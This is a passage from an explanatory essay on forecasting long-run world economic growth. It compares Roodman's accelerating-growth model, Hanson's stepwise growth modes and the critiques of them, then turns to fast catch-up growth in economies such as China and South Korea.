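The equation's predicted growth rate kept rising as GWP grew, but the actual growth rate did not. The equation gives about 7 percent for 2019, twice the actual rate. As with von Foerster's curve in 1993, the predicted level can look right when the predicted growth rate is already far off.

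The model also underpredicts growth during the industrial revolution. Roodman fitted it to data up to 1700 and simulated the period to 1820. Actual GWP in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulations. He repeated the exercise for later dates, each time using only earlier data. Actual GWP was also above the 90th percentile in 1870 and 1913, but it has been at low percentiles since 1990. If the model were right, high and low percentiles would be mixed at random instead of coming in runs.

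The model fits output per person even less well. Roodman estimates B at 1.70 for the world and 0.95 for France, which he uses to represent the frontier, but the median simulation for each reaches infinity before 6600 BCE. Output per person barely changed for thousands of years and then rose quickly, and a model with one variable cannot easily produce both periods. This is a serious weakness for forecasting living standards, although Roodman designed the model for total output and did not expect it to fit output per person as well.

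The predicted date has also moved back. With data only up to 2000, the preferred version predicted that output would become infinite in 2031. Adding data up to 2019 moved the date to 2047, so it was still 28 years away, compared with 31 years in 2000.

Davidson criticises the model for relying too heavily on the level of GWP. Using data up to 2019, its median forecast for 2020 was 7 percent growth, though growth had been far below that even before the pandemic. The growth rate has to double about 1.8 times to get from 2 to 7 percent, and about 1.8 times more to get from 7 to 24 percent, so the model starts about halfway from 2 to 24 percent. It also skips the slower half, because under superexponential growth each doubling of the growth rate takes less time than the last.

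Davidson adjusted the model so that growth in 2020 matched recent experience, then looked at when the median forecast reached explosive growth of 30 percent a year.

| Growth in 2020, percent | Median date for 30 percent growth |
|---|---|
| 7 (original model) | 2043 |
| 3.5 (average GWP growth over the previous 20 years) | About 2075 |
| 2 (recent frontier growth) | About 2110 |

Another way of adjusting to 2 percent gave dates between 2120 and 2140. Counting from 2020, the simple formula from earlier gives similar dates for 30 percent growth: 2040, 2066 and 2105.

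The adjustment to 3.5 percent is the fairer comparison, because the model forecasts GWP and 2 percent is roughly the growth rate of output per person at the frontier. Even with this adjustment, explosive growth arrives three decades later than in the original model. Davidson accepts that these adjustments may go too far if recent growth has been unusually slow, but would still give the adjusted forecasts more weight than the original. The adjusted forecasts correct the starting point but still assume that growth will speed up from there.

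### How falling fertility broke the loop

That assumption depends on extra output leading to more people, or to more of something else that produces ideas. The link between output and population ended in the leading economies in the late nineteenth century, and later in most of the world. Between the early 1950s and the late 2010s, world fertility fell from 5.0 to 2.5 births per woman, even though output per person more than quadrupled.

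Von Foerster and his students had extended a trend without separating its causes. Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026) explains that population grew quickly in the twentieth century mainly because medicine, hygiene and better food production reduced deaths, not because people decided to have more babies. Once more children survived, families had fewer babies, especially as contraception and city life spread. Another explanation for smaller families, which Roodman takes from the economist Oded Galor, is that new technology made education more valuable, so parents had fewer children and invested more in each.

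Population could not have followed the 1960 curve for much longer in any case. The curve required population growth of 4 percent a year by 2002 and 10 percent by 2017, and populations rarely grow by more than about 4 percent a year through births alone. If output had continued to accelerate, it would eventually have grown faster than population could, and income per person would have risen.

Richer societies can use their extra output to build machines instead of supporting more people. A tractor replaces farm labour but not the work of inventing a better tractor, so output can grow without a matching increase in the number of people looking for ideas.

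Davidson argues that the fall in fertility can explain both why growth accelerated over 10,000 years and why frontier growth has been steady for the last 150. He therefore prefers semi-endogenous models for ordinary forecasts. These models predict that growth will slow once population levels off, so rejecting Roodman's extrapolation does not by itself support the steady baseline.

Roodman thinks reinvestment can keep growth accelerating even as ideas get harder to find. Suppose the technology gained from a dollar of research is proportional to A^φ, where A is the level of technology. Roodman adapts the estimates of Bloom and colleagues to research spending and gets a φ of −3, which means that doubling technology cuts the gain from each dollar to an eighth. In his example economy, output can still explode as long as φ is above −9, so −3 seems to be well within the range that allows it.

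That example, however, assumes that output still increases population. If we hold population fixed in the same formula, growth accelerates only if φ is above about −1.6, so −3 is too low. The exact thresholds depend on Roodman's illustrative numbers. Growth can accelerate despite diminishing returns to research when population rises with output, but without that link, returns as poor as those measured in the twentieth century stop the acceleration.

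Using a superexponential model as the baseline therefore requires a reason to think that the loop will return. A large rise in fertility could restore it, and so could AI that does research (discussed in a later section). Davidson objects to using Roodman's dates to predict when such AI will arrive, because the extrapolation assumes that the feedback is already working. The extrapolation can be used to estimate how fast growth might accelerate once the feedback resumes, but not when it will resume.

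### What to make of infinity

Roodman takes the prediction of infinite output as a sign that the equation leaves out something that becomes important at very high growth rates. For example, the model treats innovation as a continuous stream of tiny improvements that spread instantly, whereas real inventions take time to develop and adopt. Allowing for these delays would keep output finite, but it could still become enormous. Roodman considers AI the most plausible way for that to happen.

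People would also change their behaviour if the economy changed radically, but the model keeps the shares of output they invest fixed. Roodman thinks this does little harm in a model that settles into steady growth, but it is a larger problem when growth accelerates without limit.

Limited physical resources could turn accelerating growth into collapse. Production needs usable energy, and Earth gets only a limited flow of it from the sun and the planet's interior. Roodman simulates an economy with a stock of natural resources that slowly renews itself but shrinks when people produce more. The renewal at first brings the economic takeoff forward by about a thousand years. Rapid growth then uses up the resources, and output falls to almost nothing.

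The simulation shows that growth in a model can accelerate as it did in history and then end in a crash instead of reaching an impossible infinity, so that infinity is not a sufficient reason to dismiss accelerating growth. The simulation is not a forecast of environmental collapse, particularly since people might switch to cleaner energy or use fewer resources as the danger became clear.

In another pair of simulations, Roodman starts two economies with stocks of technology, capital and education that differ by only about 0.3 percent. One economy eventually takes off and reaches infinity around 1800, while the other declines. He concludes that the world economy may be much less stable than the last two centuries suggest, and that the future could bring an explosion, a collapse or a mixture of both. He mentions pandemics, nuclear winter and a disaster caused by AI as other ways growth could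 end badly.

The claim that growth is unstable is broader and easier to defend than a prediction of infinite output in 2047, but it is less useful as a baseline because forecasters can't use it to predict which way growth will go, or when. World population also shows that an accelerating trend can end without an explosion or a collapse. Its growth rate peaked three years after von Foerster's paper and has fallen gradually for most of the time since.

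## Growth in a few separate jumps

In the stepwise baseline, the agricultural and industrial revolutions account for nearly all of the acceleration in growth, whereas on Roodman's accelerating trend they are minor departures from a single curve. Robin Hanson developed the best-known stepwise model, in which each era is a growth mode with its own doubling time.

### Three modes in two million years

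In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) fits a model to 54 estimates of world output going back to 2 million BCE. The figures here come from the May 2000 revision unless stated otherwise. From 10,000 BCE, he uses DeLong's estimates. DeLong started from population figures and inferred early output per person from population growth, since poor populations grow faster when they have more to eat. For earlier periods, Hanson relies on research, much of it genetic, that suggests there were about 10,000 people in 2 million BCE and half a million around 750,000 BCE.

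His first model adds together several economies, each growing exponentially. Suppose an old economy produces 1,000 units a year and doubles every 100 years, while a new one produces 1 unit and doubles every 10 years. The new economy adds little to total output for decades, but after 120 years it produces 4,096 units and the old one 2,297. Total growth has then risen from 0.7 to 4.8 percent a year.

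Four such terms fit the data with an average error of 1.8 percent. The best hyperbolic curve, which reaches infinity in 2004, has an average error of 10 percent, but it has at most three adjustable numbers, while the sum has eight. One of the four terms, with a doubling time of 58 years, matches no obvious era. It is needed because growth rose more gradually between the farming and industrial eras than a simple sum of the other three allows.

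Hanson's preferred model therefore lets the speed of each transition vary. It combines an old economy x and a new economy y using a formula that economists call constant elasticity of substitution (CES):

output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

If a is 1, this is the simple sum. If a is large, output is close to whichever of x and y is larger, so growth switches quickly to the new rate. If a is close to zero, growth changes slowly. Hanson estimates a at 2.4 for the transition to farming and 0.094 for the transition to industry. He interprets the first number as a sign that farming substituted for hunting, because hunters and farmers competed for the same land and labour. Industry and farming complemented each other, since better farming freed workers for factories, which in turn supplied the farms.

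With three modes, this version fits slightly better than the four-term sum and has the same number of adjustable numbers.

| Mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Speed compared with the previous mode | Growth in output due to the mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE | 150 times | 480-fold (8.9 doublings) |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE | 250 times | 190-fold (7.6 doublings) |
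| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | 140 times | At least 590-fold so far (9.2 doublings) |

The first speed ratio compares economic growth under hunting with the earlier growth of animal brains. Fossils suggest that the largest brain size doubled about every 34 million years, and Hanson treats this as the growth mode before human economies.

A doubling time of 6.3 years means growth of almost 12 percent a year, which the world economy has never approached. In Hanson's preferred model, the industrial transition is so gradual that the old and new modes only reach equal weight in 2020. The model predicts growth of about 5.7 percent that year, the average of the two modes' rates, and faster growth afterward. Actual growth averaged 3.6 percent in the 2010s. DeLong's series includes a fourfold allowance for better products since 1800, which would add about 0.7 points a year if spread evenly, but growth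 would still be well below the prediction. The slow growth of recent decades is a problem for Hanson's model as well as for Roodman's.

### Projecting the next mode

Hanson projects a fourth mode by assuming that it will resemble the earlier ones in how much faster it grows than the mode before it and in how many times the economy doubles before it begins.

The industrial doubling time of 6.3 years is about 329 weeks. If the next mode is faster by the same factor as an earlier one (roughly 250, 150 or 140, from the table), the economy would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks.

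If industry dominates for as many doublings as farming did, the next growth mode takes over in 2067. Farming doubled 7.6 times between 4856 BCE and 2020, and 7.6 industrial doublings at 6.3 years each take 48 years. Hunting's 8.9 doublings would give 2075, and the 16 doublings of animal brains would give 2120.

Hanson also counts doublings by how much each mode raised world output, including any growth before the mode became dominant. By that count, industry has already gone through more doublings than either farming or hunting did, and the next mode is overdue.

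| Model and way of counting | Dates for the next mode | Its doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| CES, doublings while a mode dominates | 2067, 2075 or 2120 | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks |
| CES, doublings of world output | 1976, 1996 or 2072 | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks |
| Sum of four terms, doublings of world output | 1963, 2032, 2066 or 2162 | About 3 weeks to 4 years |

A transition might come with little warning. In Hanson's illustration, it first becomes noticeable in 2041, when it raises the growth rate by only 6 percent of its previous value. By 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than it did between 2 million BCE and 2040.

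Hanson tested the models by fitting them to data up to 1900. The four-term sum predicted 35-fold growth in output over the next century, close to the actual 37-fold. The CES model predicted only 22-fold growth. Its industrial doubling time was almost right, at 6.4 years, but it predicted that industry would become dominant in about 2060 instead of 2020. An error of that kind also moves the projected date of the next mode by about 40 years.

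A single ancient observation can matter almost as much. The long doubling time for the hunting era comes from assuming that the population grew from 10,000 in 2 million BCE to about 4 million in 10,000 BCE, which takes 8.6 doublings. Starting from 100,000 people takes only 5.3. The doubling time for hunting then becomes about 375,000 years, the 2075 date moves to about 2054, and the fastest projected doubling time falls from 9 days to less than 6. An error of this size is possible because genetic studies estimate the effective population size, a measure of genetic diversity that can be far below the number of people alive.

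Hanson's own revisions show how much the early data matter. *Re: Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?* (Finney, 2000), a mailing-list post, quotes a March 2000 draft in which the hunting economy doubled every 130,000 years, only about ten times faster than the growth mode before it. If the next speed-up were that small, the economy would double every seven months. In April, Hanson announced that he had replaced the prehistoric population figures. He now also counted animal brains as the earliest mode, and every speed-up was more than a hundredfold. In *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, Hanson later called the changes in growth rates "remarkably consistent", but the consistency depends partly on these choices.

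### What two transitions can support

Excluding animal brains, which are not a measure of output, leaves two speed ratios, about 250 and 140, which could be close by chance. If the ratios are random draws from a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a standard 95 percent range for the next ratio runs from 0.5 to almost 70,000. The economy's doubling time could then be anywhere from 12 years to less than an hour. Adding the ratio for brains narrows the range to between 40 and 760, or a doubling time between about eight weeks and three days. Most of the forecast's apparent precision therefore comes from fossil data on animal brains.

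Both ranges also depend on the assumption that there will be another jump and that it will resemble the earlier ones. Two past transitions are enough to show that growth can rise a hundredfold or more, but not to predict how large the next jump would be or when it would come. In the December 2000 version, Hanson claims only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century.

We can test some of the model's claims about the past against new evidence. Hanson's *Testing My Growth Model* explains that growth should have accelerated smoothly from about 100,000 years ago until farming was well established, without the revolution in human behaviour that some researchers place 50,000 years ago. Hanson cites discoveries of stone-tipped spears much older than expected and of a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan with features of later villages. These finds support gradual change, but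 we would also expect gradual change from a single accelerating trend, so they do little to help us choose between the two models.

### How much we know about ancient growth

Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, defends a looser version of the stepwise view that does not depend on Hanson's ratios. In this version, the industrial revolution was a single change with its own causes. Garfinkel mainly disputes Kremer's claim that the growth rate rose in proportion to the size of the economy (a scale effect, B, of 1) from the beginning of farming until the twentieth century.

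Garfinkel first objects that much of the early data is guesswork. As far as he can tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE come from one speculative paragraph in an older book. Kremer, DeLong and Roodman also use the same population atlas for much of the period, so the agreement between their results is not independent confirmation.

The early acceleration in Roodman's data depends on an uncertain estimate of population in the year 1. Growth doubles from 0.04 percent a year before the year 1 to 0.08 percent a year between then and 1500, but he gives that population estimate a margin of plus or minus 75 percent. If population and output in the year 1 were 75 percent higher than he estimates, growth was about 0.045 percent a year in both periods.

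Garfinkel also fitted the formula to population estimates starting in 10,000 BCE. With data up to 1700, the plausible range for B is roughly −0.2 to 0.5. B becomes clearly positive only when he includes data up to about 1750. When he gives longer intervals more weight, B is positive for most of the earlier period too, but this depends mainly on one observation, the growth between 10,000 and 5000 BCE, when farming began. A positive B for all of history is weak evidence of a smooth law, because the same method would also find a positive B if growth had jumped just once, from zero before 1700 to a steady 2 percent afterwards.

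Archaeologists also estimate ancient populations by counting the datable human remains, charcoal and other deposits from each period. Most of the regional curves that Garfinkel examined show a short surge, which researchers often attribute to intensive farming, and many then level off or decline. This looks more like jumps than smooth acceleration. But deposits decay, and people leave different traces when their way of life changes. Garfinkel gives about a one-in-three chance that these data are useless for choosing between the two views.

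### Was the industrial revolution a separate event?

Britain industrialised first, which is odd if larger populations simply produce more ideas. China had roughly 30 times as many people and comparable technology, but made little technological progress in the same period. Garfinkel points out that earlier Chinese growth came largely from new crops, new farmland and wider markets. Almost all energy also came from plants, which people ate, fed to animals or burned, so the supply of fertile land limited production.

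Garfinkel cites the economic historian Robert Allen, who argues that expanding trade raised English wages while coal was unusually cheap. Machines that saved labour and burned coal therefore became profitable in England first. Once these machines existed, further invention could keep growth going, and the machines spread to other countries. In this account, the industrial revolution depended on a particular combination of wages, fuel and trade, and a larger world population alone would not have caused it. Garfinkel says most prominent economic historians favour this general kind of explanation, although they disagree about the causes.

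In the discussion below Garfinkel's essay, Roodman replied that what matters is whether B is above zero, not whether it equals 1, because any positive B makes growth accelerate, and Garfinkel agreed. Garfinkel's range for B before 1700 excludes 1 but includes zero and, at its upper end, 0.5, which is close to Roodman's estimate. The early data therefore count against Kremer's version of the smooth law, but they cannot settle whether growth accelerated more slowly or not at all.

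Roodman also objected that nobody can judge whether a curve fits "roughly" without stating how its errors should behave, because any curve fits if the errors can take any form. Garfinkel and Hanson did not test whether the errors in their fit were random. Roodman ran this test on his own model and found that it had trouble with the industrial revolution, so he accepts that growth may have come in jumps. He also gives substantial weight to the possibility that there will be no more jumps.

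The stepwise view lacks a theory of why jumps happen. Taken literally, Hanson's model implies that an industrial economy already existed 2 million years ago but was too small to notice. Hanson suggests a more plausible mechanism, in which a faster growth mode becomes possible only once the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology, but he does not estimate those thresholds.

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, defended smooth acceleration in the same discussion. He agreed that the figures for the year 1 may be too poor to use, but he thought this mostly leaves us with our prior beliefs. He argued that these should favour one accelerating process over three eras with separate growth rates, because a single process needs fewer assumptions. He also pointed out that the growth rate rose over several centuries after 1500, which doesn't fit well with two constant rates. Garfinkel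 replied that a transition can take a few centuries, and that the arrival of American crops such as maize and potatoes may have caused much of the early population growth.

They also disagreed about what would have happened without Britain. Christiano thought China might well have industrialised within about 500 years, a delay within the normal random variation of Roodman's model. Garfinkel cites estimates that Chinese industry halved and income per person fell by a quarter between 1600 and 1840, and says that few historians think China was close to an industrial revolution. Both claims could be true, since China could have been centuries away from industrialising and still have done so within 500 years, which is a short delay in a model covering 12,000 years.

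Holden Karnofsky had used the accelerating trend to argue that explosive growth this century is plausible. In *A note on historical economic growth*, he still considers acceleration a reasonable but ambiguous fit to the data. If better data ruled it out, he would turn to Hanson's modes, which also allow a dramatic jump this century. He admits that his case would then be somewhat weaker and that there is no strong reason to expect the modes to follow a regular pattern. His theoretical argument that automating research could speed up growth would remain.

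None of the participants thinks that steady growth describes all of history, or that the ancient data can prove that growth follows a smooth law. They disagree about how much weight to give a simple equation compared with historians' accounts of particular causes, and better statistical analysis of the existing data is unlikely to resolve that.

### A date or a rate

The choice between the two readings matters because a smooth law gives a date, while a history of rare jumps gives only an estimate of how often jumps occur. The date also depends on the period used to estimate the law. In AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends*, growth from about the year 0 to 500 implies infinite output somewhere between 1700 and 2000, growth from 500 to 1000 implies about 2100, and growth from 1300 to 1950 implies the late twentieth century.

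The simplest estimate of the rate is two jumps in about 10,000 years, or one every 5,000 years. If a jump is equally likely in every year, the chance of one is about 0.5 percent between 2026 and 2050 and 1.5 percent between 2026 and 2100.

But people produced far less in a year in 5000 BCE than they do now. If new modes depend on how much people produce and try out, we should count doublings of output instead of years. Christiano prefers this approach. By Roodman's figures, GWP has doubled about 16 times since 10,000 BCE, which makes one jump every 8 doublings. At 3 percent growth, the economy doubles once by 2050 and about three times by 2100, so the chance of a jump rises to 12 percent by 2050 and 33 percent by 2100.

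The table also shows what happens if we start in 2 million BCE and use Hanson's figures, which give about 26 doublings.

| Period and unit | Average gap between jumps | Chance of a jump by 2050 | Chance of a jump by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last 10,000 years, in years | 5,000 years | 0.5 percent | 1.5 percent |
| Last 2 million years, in years | 1 million years | 0.002 percent | 0.007 percent |
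| Since 10,000 BCE, in doublings | 8 doublings | 12 percent | 33 percent |
| Last 2 million years, in doublings | 13 doublings | 8 percent | 22 percent |

Counting in doublings makes the rate depend less on when the period starts. Moving the start changes the yearly rate by a factor of 200, but the rate per doubling by less than a factor of two. Doublings also fit the spacing of the two jumps better than years do. In Hanson's data, hunting dominated for about 290 times as many years as farming, but output doubled a similar number of times in both periods. This is only one comparison, though, and the number of hunting doublings depends on the population in 2 million BCE, which is uncertain.

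The estimate of one jump per 8 doublings is very uncertain because it is based on only two events. A standard 95 percent range runs from one jump per 66 doublings to about one per 2, which puts the chance of a jump by 2100 between 5 and 76 percent. The chance also depends on how fast the economy grows before the jump. Under additive growth, the economy would double less than twice by 2100, and the central estimate of the chance would fall from 33 to 19 percent.

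The rate also depends on what counts as a jump. Philippon's breaks in TFP growth, for example, are smaller and more frequent. And if the industrial revolution had its own causes, as Garfinkel believes, it may be a mistake to group it with the beginning of farming. Even so, Garfinkel thinks an outside view based on two past jumps should give a better than even chance of at least one more. That estimate has no deadline, so the chance this century could still be small. At a rate of one jump every 5,000 years, another is very likely if civilisation lasts long enough, but the chance of one by 2100 is only 1.5 percent.

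## Growth above seven percent in the record so far

Some countries have grown by 7 percent a year or more for decades, even though frontier growth has stayed near 2 percent. This makes 7 percent growth for the whole world seem more plausible only if the world could do what those countries did.

### The world and the frontier

World output has not grown by 7 percent in any year since 1961, when the World Bank's annual growth figures begin. On World Bank data, growth peaked at 6.6 percent in 1964, which combines a 4.4 percent rise in output per person (*Constant GDP per capita for the World*) with population growth (*Population Growth for World*). Growth was about as fast in the 2021 rebound from the pandemic, at 6.4 percent according to the World Bank and 6.7 percent according to the IMF. The median forecast of Roodman's model for 2020, 7 percent, would therefore have been a record.

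The fastest ten years were 1963 to 1973, when GWP grew by 5.3 percent a year. Output per person contributed 3.2 percentage points and population 2.1. In the ten years to 2024, growth averaged 2.8 percent. The annual figures do not show whether growth reached 7 percent in any single year of the 1950s, but it averaged 4.7 percent over the decade in Roodman's data.

The United States has grown much faster than 7 percent, though only in unusual circumstances. The table uses the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Real gross domestic product (chain-type quantity index)*, which starts in 1929.

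| Period | Growth of total US output, percent a year | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| 1933–1937 | 9.4 | Recovery from the Great Depression |
| 1940–1943 | 17.9 | Mobilisation for war |
| 1958–1968 | 4.9 | Fastest ten years since 1950 |
| 2015–2025 | 2.4 | The latest ten years |

In 1933 a large share of workers and factories in the United States stood idle, and putting them back to work raised output quickly. Even so, output in 1937 was only 5 or 6 percent above its 1929 level. The war then brought the fastest growth on record, but output fell by more than 13 percent between 1944 and 1947 as military production ended. Growth averaged 3.4 percent a year from 1929 to 1947.

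Since 1950, US growth has reached 7 percent in only four years: 1950, 1951, 1955 and 1984. Three of these came during recoveries from recessions, and 1951 was the first full year of the Korean War. During the postwar boom from 1950 to 1973, total output grew by 4.0 percent a year, but output per person grew by only 2.5 percent because the population was also growing.

### Thirteen economies

*The Growth Report* (2008), by the Commission on Growth and Development, is the best-known study of very fast growth. The commission's members were mostly political leaders and officials from developing countries, plus the economists Robert Solow and Michael Spence. The commission found 13 economies that had grown by an average of at least 7 percent a year for 25 years or more since 1950.

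The commission's 7 percent refers to total output. The table's last column shows how fast income per person grew from the start of each period to 2005, calculated from the commission's income figures.

| Economy | Period of fast growth | Income per person at the start, in 2000 dollars | Income per person in 2005, in 2000 dollars | Growth per person to 2005, percent a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botswana | 1960–2005 | 210 | 3,800 | 6.6 |
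| Brazil | 1950–1980 | 960 | 4,000 | 2.6 |
| China | 1961–2005 | 105 | 1,400 | 6.1 |
| Hong Kong | 1960–1997 | 3,100 | 29,900 | 5.2 |
| Indonesia | 1966–1997 | 200 | 900 | 3.9 |
| Japan | 1950–1983 | 3,500 | 39,600 | 4.5 |
| Malaysia | 1967–1997 | 790 | 4,400 | 4.6 |
| Malta | 1963–1994 | 1,100 | 9,600 | 5.3 |
| Oman | 1960–1999 | 950 | 9,000 | 5.1 |
| Singapore | 1967–2002 | 2,200 | 25,400 | 6.6 |
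| South Korea | 1960–2001 | 1,100 | 13,200 | 5.7 |
| Taiwan | 1965–2002 | 1,500 | 16,400 | 6.2 |
| Thailand | 1960–1997 | 330 | 2,400 | 4.5 |

None of the 13 reaches 7 percent by this measure. For Brazil and some others, the calculation includes many slower years after the boom. Botswana and China were still growing fast in 2005, but they also fall short because part of their growth only kept pace with their rising populations.

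The commission found that these economies had five things in common. They made full use of the world economy, kept inflation and public debt under reasonable control, saved and invested a lot, let markets allocate resources, and had capable governments committed to growth. Otherwise they varied widely. When the commission reported, China had well over a billion people and Malta had fewer than half a million. Hong Kong's government largely left business alone, while others gave favoured industries tax breaks and cheap credit.

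A list of features that successful countries share is weak evidence of what made them succeed, because other countries may have had the same features and grown slowly. Brazil also fits the list poorly. It protected its industries from foreign competition, and exports never rose much above 12 percent of output. After the oil shock of 1973, the government turned further inward and borrowed heavily. When interest rates jumped in 1979, the country fell into a debt crisis that lasted more than a decade.

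### Oil booms and recoveries

Some very fast growth has little to do with development. When a country starts pumping oil, its GDP rises by the value of that oil, even if nothing else in the economy changes. Guyana, where large-scale offshore production began in December 2019, is a recent example.

Many countries have grown faster than seven percent a year. In *Learning from Double-Digit Growth Experiences*, Werker (2012) found 33 countries whose total output grew by at least 10 percent a year for eight years or more between 1960 and 2010. Each had one such episode. Natural resources drove or enabled 17 of the episodes, and nine were at least partly recoveries from war. Liberia's episode ran from 1992 to 2004, when it was recovering from a collapse in income.

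Neither kind of growth can continue for long, because a new oil field raises output growth only while production is increasing, and a recovery ends once the country has rebuilt. Excluding Oman for its oil and Botswana for its diamonds leaves 11 of the commission's 13 economies. South Korea is one of them. It does not appear among Werker's episodes because it never averaged 10 percent growth for eight years, but it became rich by growing somewhat more slowly for four decades.

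### How catch-up growth works

Poor countries can grow faster than rich ones mainly because, as the commission puts it, "it is easier to learn something than it is to invent it." Cotton mills in Osaka overtook those of Lancashire by copying British designs and improving on them. Sony later licensed technology from the American company RCA and used it to overtake RCA in small radios. Malaysia instead gave foreign electronics firms tax holidays so that they would bring their methods with them.

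New factories also need customers. In a poor country the home market is small, so a producer who makes much more of something soon has to cut its price. Producers can avoid this problem by exporting, because the world market is so much larger. Manufactured exports from Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan grew by almost 13 percent a year, from $4.6 billion in 1962 to $715 billion in 2004 (in 2000 dollars).

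Countries also need savings to pay for the factories. In the mid-1970s, Southeast Asia and Latin America saved similar shares of their income, but twenty years later the Asian share was about 20 percentage points higher. China saved more than a third of its national income in each of the 25 years before the commission's report.

Moving workers off farms raises output further. In Malaysia, farming's share of employment fell from 40 percent in 1975 to about 15 percent in 2000. If a worker in a town produces four times as much as a worker on a farm, this shift alone would have raised average output per worker by 27 percent, or about 1 percent a year.

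A rough growth account for China shows how much each source could contribute. Output per person grew by 8.6 percent a year from 1991 to 2010, according to Pritchett and Summers (2014), in *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean*. The other numbers here are round assumptions. If population and the workforce each grew by 1 percent a year, total output grew by 9.7 percent. If China invested 36 percent of output, its capital was worth 2.4 years of output, and 5 percent of that capital wore out each year, then

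growth of capital = 0.36 / 2.4 − 0.05 = 0.10, or 10 percent a year

The table splits total growth between capital, labour and TFP as in the first section, for two values of the capital share, α.

| Source of growth | Percentage points a year if α is one third | Percentage points a year if α is one half |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 3.3 | 5.0 |
| Labour | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| TFP | 5.7 | 4.2 |
| Total | 9.7 | 9.7 |

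Whether capital or TFP contributed more depends on α, which is hard to measure. But even the lower TFP figure is about four times the average US rate over the last half century. China's TFP growth includes the gains from methods that Chinese firms copied from abroad and from people leaving farms, so it does not mean that China invented new technology four times as fast as the US.

Without any TFP growth, the same investment would have produced total growth of only 4 to 5.5 percent at first. Growth would then have fallen gradually towards the workforce's growth rate of 1 percent, as in the Solow model.

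### How long fast growth lasts

Pritchett and Summers use the word "Asiaphoria" for the belief that China and India will keep growing as fast as they have recently. To test such forecasts, they calculated the growth of output per person in up to 142 countries for each decade since 1950 from the Penn World Table, a database of national accounts. They then checked how well growth in one decade predicted growth in the next.

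A country's growth in one decade predicted very little about its growth in the next. The correlation between neighbouring decades was between 0.34 and 0.36 until the 1990s, and only 0.24 between the 1990s and the 2000s. (A correlation of 1 means a perfect straight-line relationship, and 0 means none.) Growth in one decade therefore explained between 6 and 13 percent of the differences between countries in the next. Between the 1970s and the 2000s, the correlation was about zero.

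A country that grew 4 percentage points faster than average in one decade tended to grow only about 1.2 points faster than average in the next. This is regression to the mean, which happens whenever an unusually good result depends partly on temporary causes, such as a one-time reform, high export prices or luck.

Forecasters tend to underestimate how much countries' growth rates return toward the average. Pritchett and Summers compared the IMF's 2013 forecasts for 2014 to 2018 with each country's growth over the previous decade. In the forecasts, about 48 percent of the differences in growth between countries persisted, compared with only about 26 percent over similar periods in earlier data.

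The same test helps explain why extrapolation works so well at the frontier. Pritchett and Summers show that extending Denmark's growth rate from before and during the First World War, 1.9 percent a year, would have predicted its output per person in 2010 to within about 1 percent. Denmark was already growing close to the world average, so extrapolation and regression to the mean gave nearly the same forecast, and the accuracy of that forecast doesn't justify extrapolating a boom in a poor country.

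They also studied how booms end by dividing each country's history into episodes of at least eight years. In 28 episodes, output per person grew by more than 6 percent a year. The median length of these episodes was nine years, and median growth afterwards was 2.1 percent, almost exactly the world average. Brazil's output per person grew by 5.2 percent a year from 1967 to 1980, just below the cutoff, and then hardly grew for 22 years.

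Seven of the 28 episodes were still going when the data ended, so the median of nine years may be too low. But even if all seven went on for decades, the median would rise only to 11 years. Of the 21 episodes that had ended, 19 ended in a slowdown. The other two, in South Korea and China, ended with growth rising even further.

In these data, output per person grew by about 8.2 percent a year for 33 years in China, 6.9 percent for 29 years in South Korea, and 6.8 percent for 32 years in Taiwan. No other economy stayed above 6 percent for more than 15 years. Sustained growth of 7 percent a year in output per person is therefore much rarer than the commission's list of 13 might suggest.

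### The forecasts for China and India

Pritchett and Summers used these patterns to forecast growth in China and India. Their equation predicts a country's growth from its growth in the previous decade and its income level. It includes income because poorer countries have more room to catch up.

| Growth of output per person, percent a year | China | India |
|---|---|---|
| Actual, 2000–2010 | 9.7 | 6.0 |
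| Predicted, 2013–2023 | 5.0 | 4.2 |
| Predicted, 2023–2033 | 3.3 | 3.9 |

Under these forecasts, the two economies together would be about $42 trillion smaller by 2033 than if growth had continued at its old rate. For comparison, the world economy produced about $73 trillion in 2013.

The equation has predicted growth well so far. Official figures put total growth in both China and India at roughly 6 percent a year from 2013 to 2023, or about 5.5 percent per person in China and a little under 5 percent in India. China grew about half a percentage point faster than forecast but about four points slower than it had before. India's growth was between its forecast and its earlier rate, somewhat closer to the forecast. These comparisons are approximate because the pandemic lowered both averages and some economists doubt China's official figures.

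Pritchett and Summers also warned that China's growth might stop suddenly, as Brazil's did, though they did not predict it. That has not happened. An IMF forecast reported in Trading Economics' *Full Year GDP Growth* puts China's growth at 4.5 percent in 2026, above the 3.3 percent that the equation gives for this decade.

One objection to the equation is that booms may last longer than slumps. Pritchett and Summers tested this and found that about 44 percent of above-average growth carried over into the next decade, compared with 7 percent of below-average growth. Even with the higher figure, the equation forecasts growth of only about 5 percent for China and 3.8 percent for India.

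### What institutions and investment can explain

The 11 economies left after we set aside oil and diamonds show that high investment under a reasonably capable government can sustain 7 percent growth for decades, but not that good institutions are enough or matter most. Werker compared his double-digit growers with 148 episodes of 6 to 7 percent growth. The faster growers invested more, but they had weaker property rights and scored worse on average on every measure of the business environment. Many were oil producers, which probably explains part of the difference.

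Pritchett and Summers add that institutions change slowly, while growth rates vary widely from decade to decade. Institutions may therefore determine how rich a country eventually becomes more than how fast it grows in a given decade. They suspect that some booms depend on deals between firms and particular rulers, which can collapse when those rulers lose power. In 22 cases where a country with above-average growth made a large and rapid move to democracy, growth fell in all but one, by an average of 3.5 percentage points. Regression to the mean would account for roughly half of that fall, which weakens the evidence that the transition itself reduced growth.

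### Without a frontier to copy

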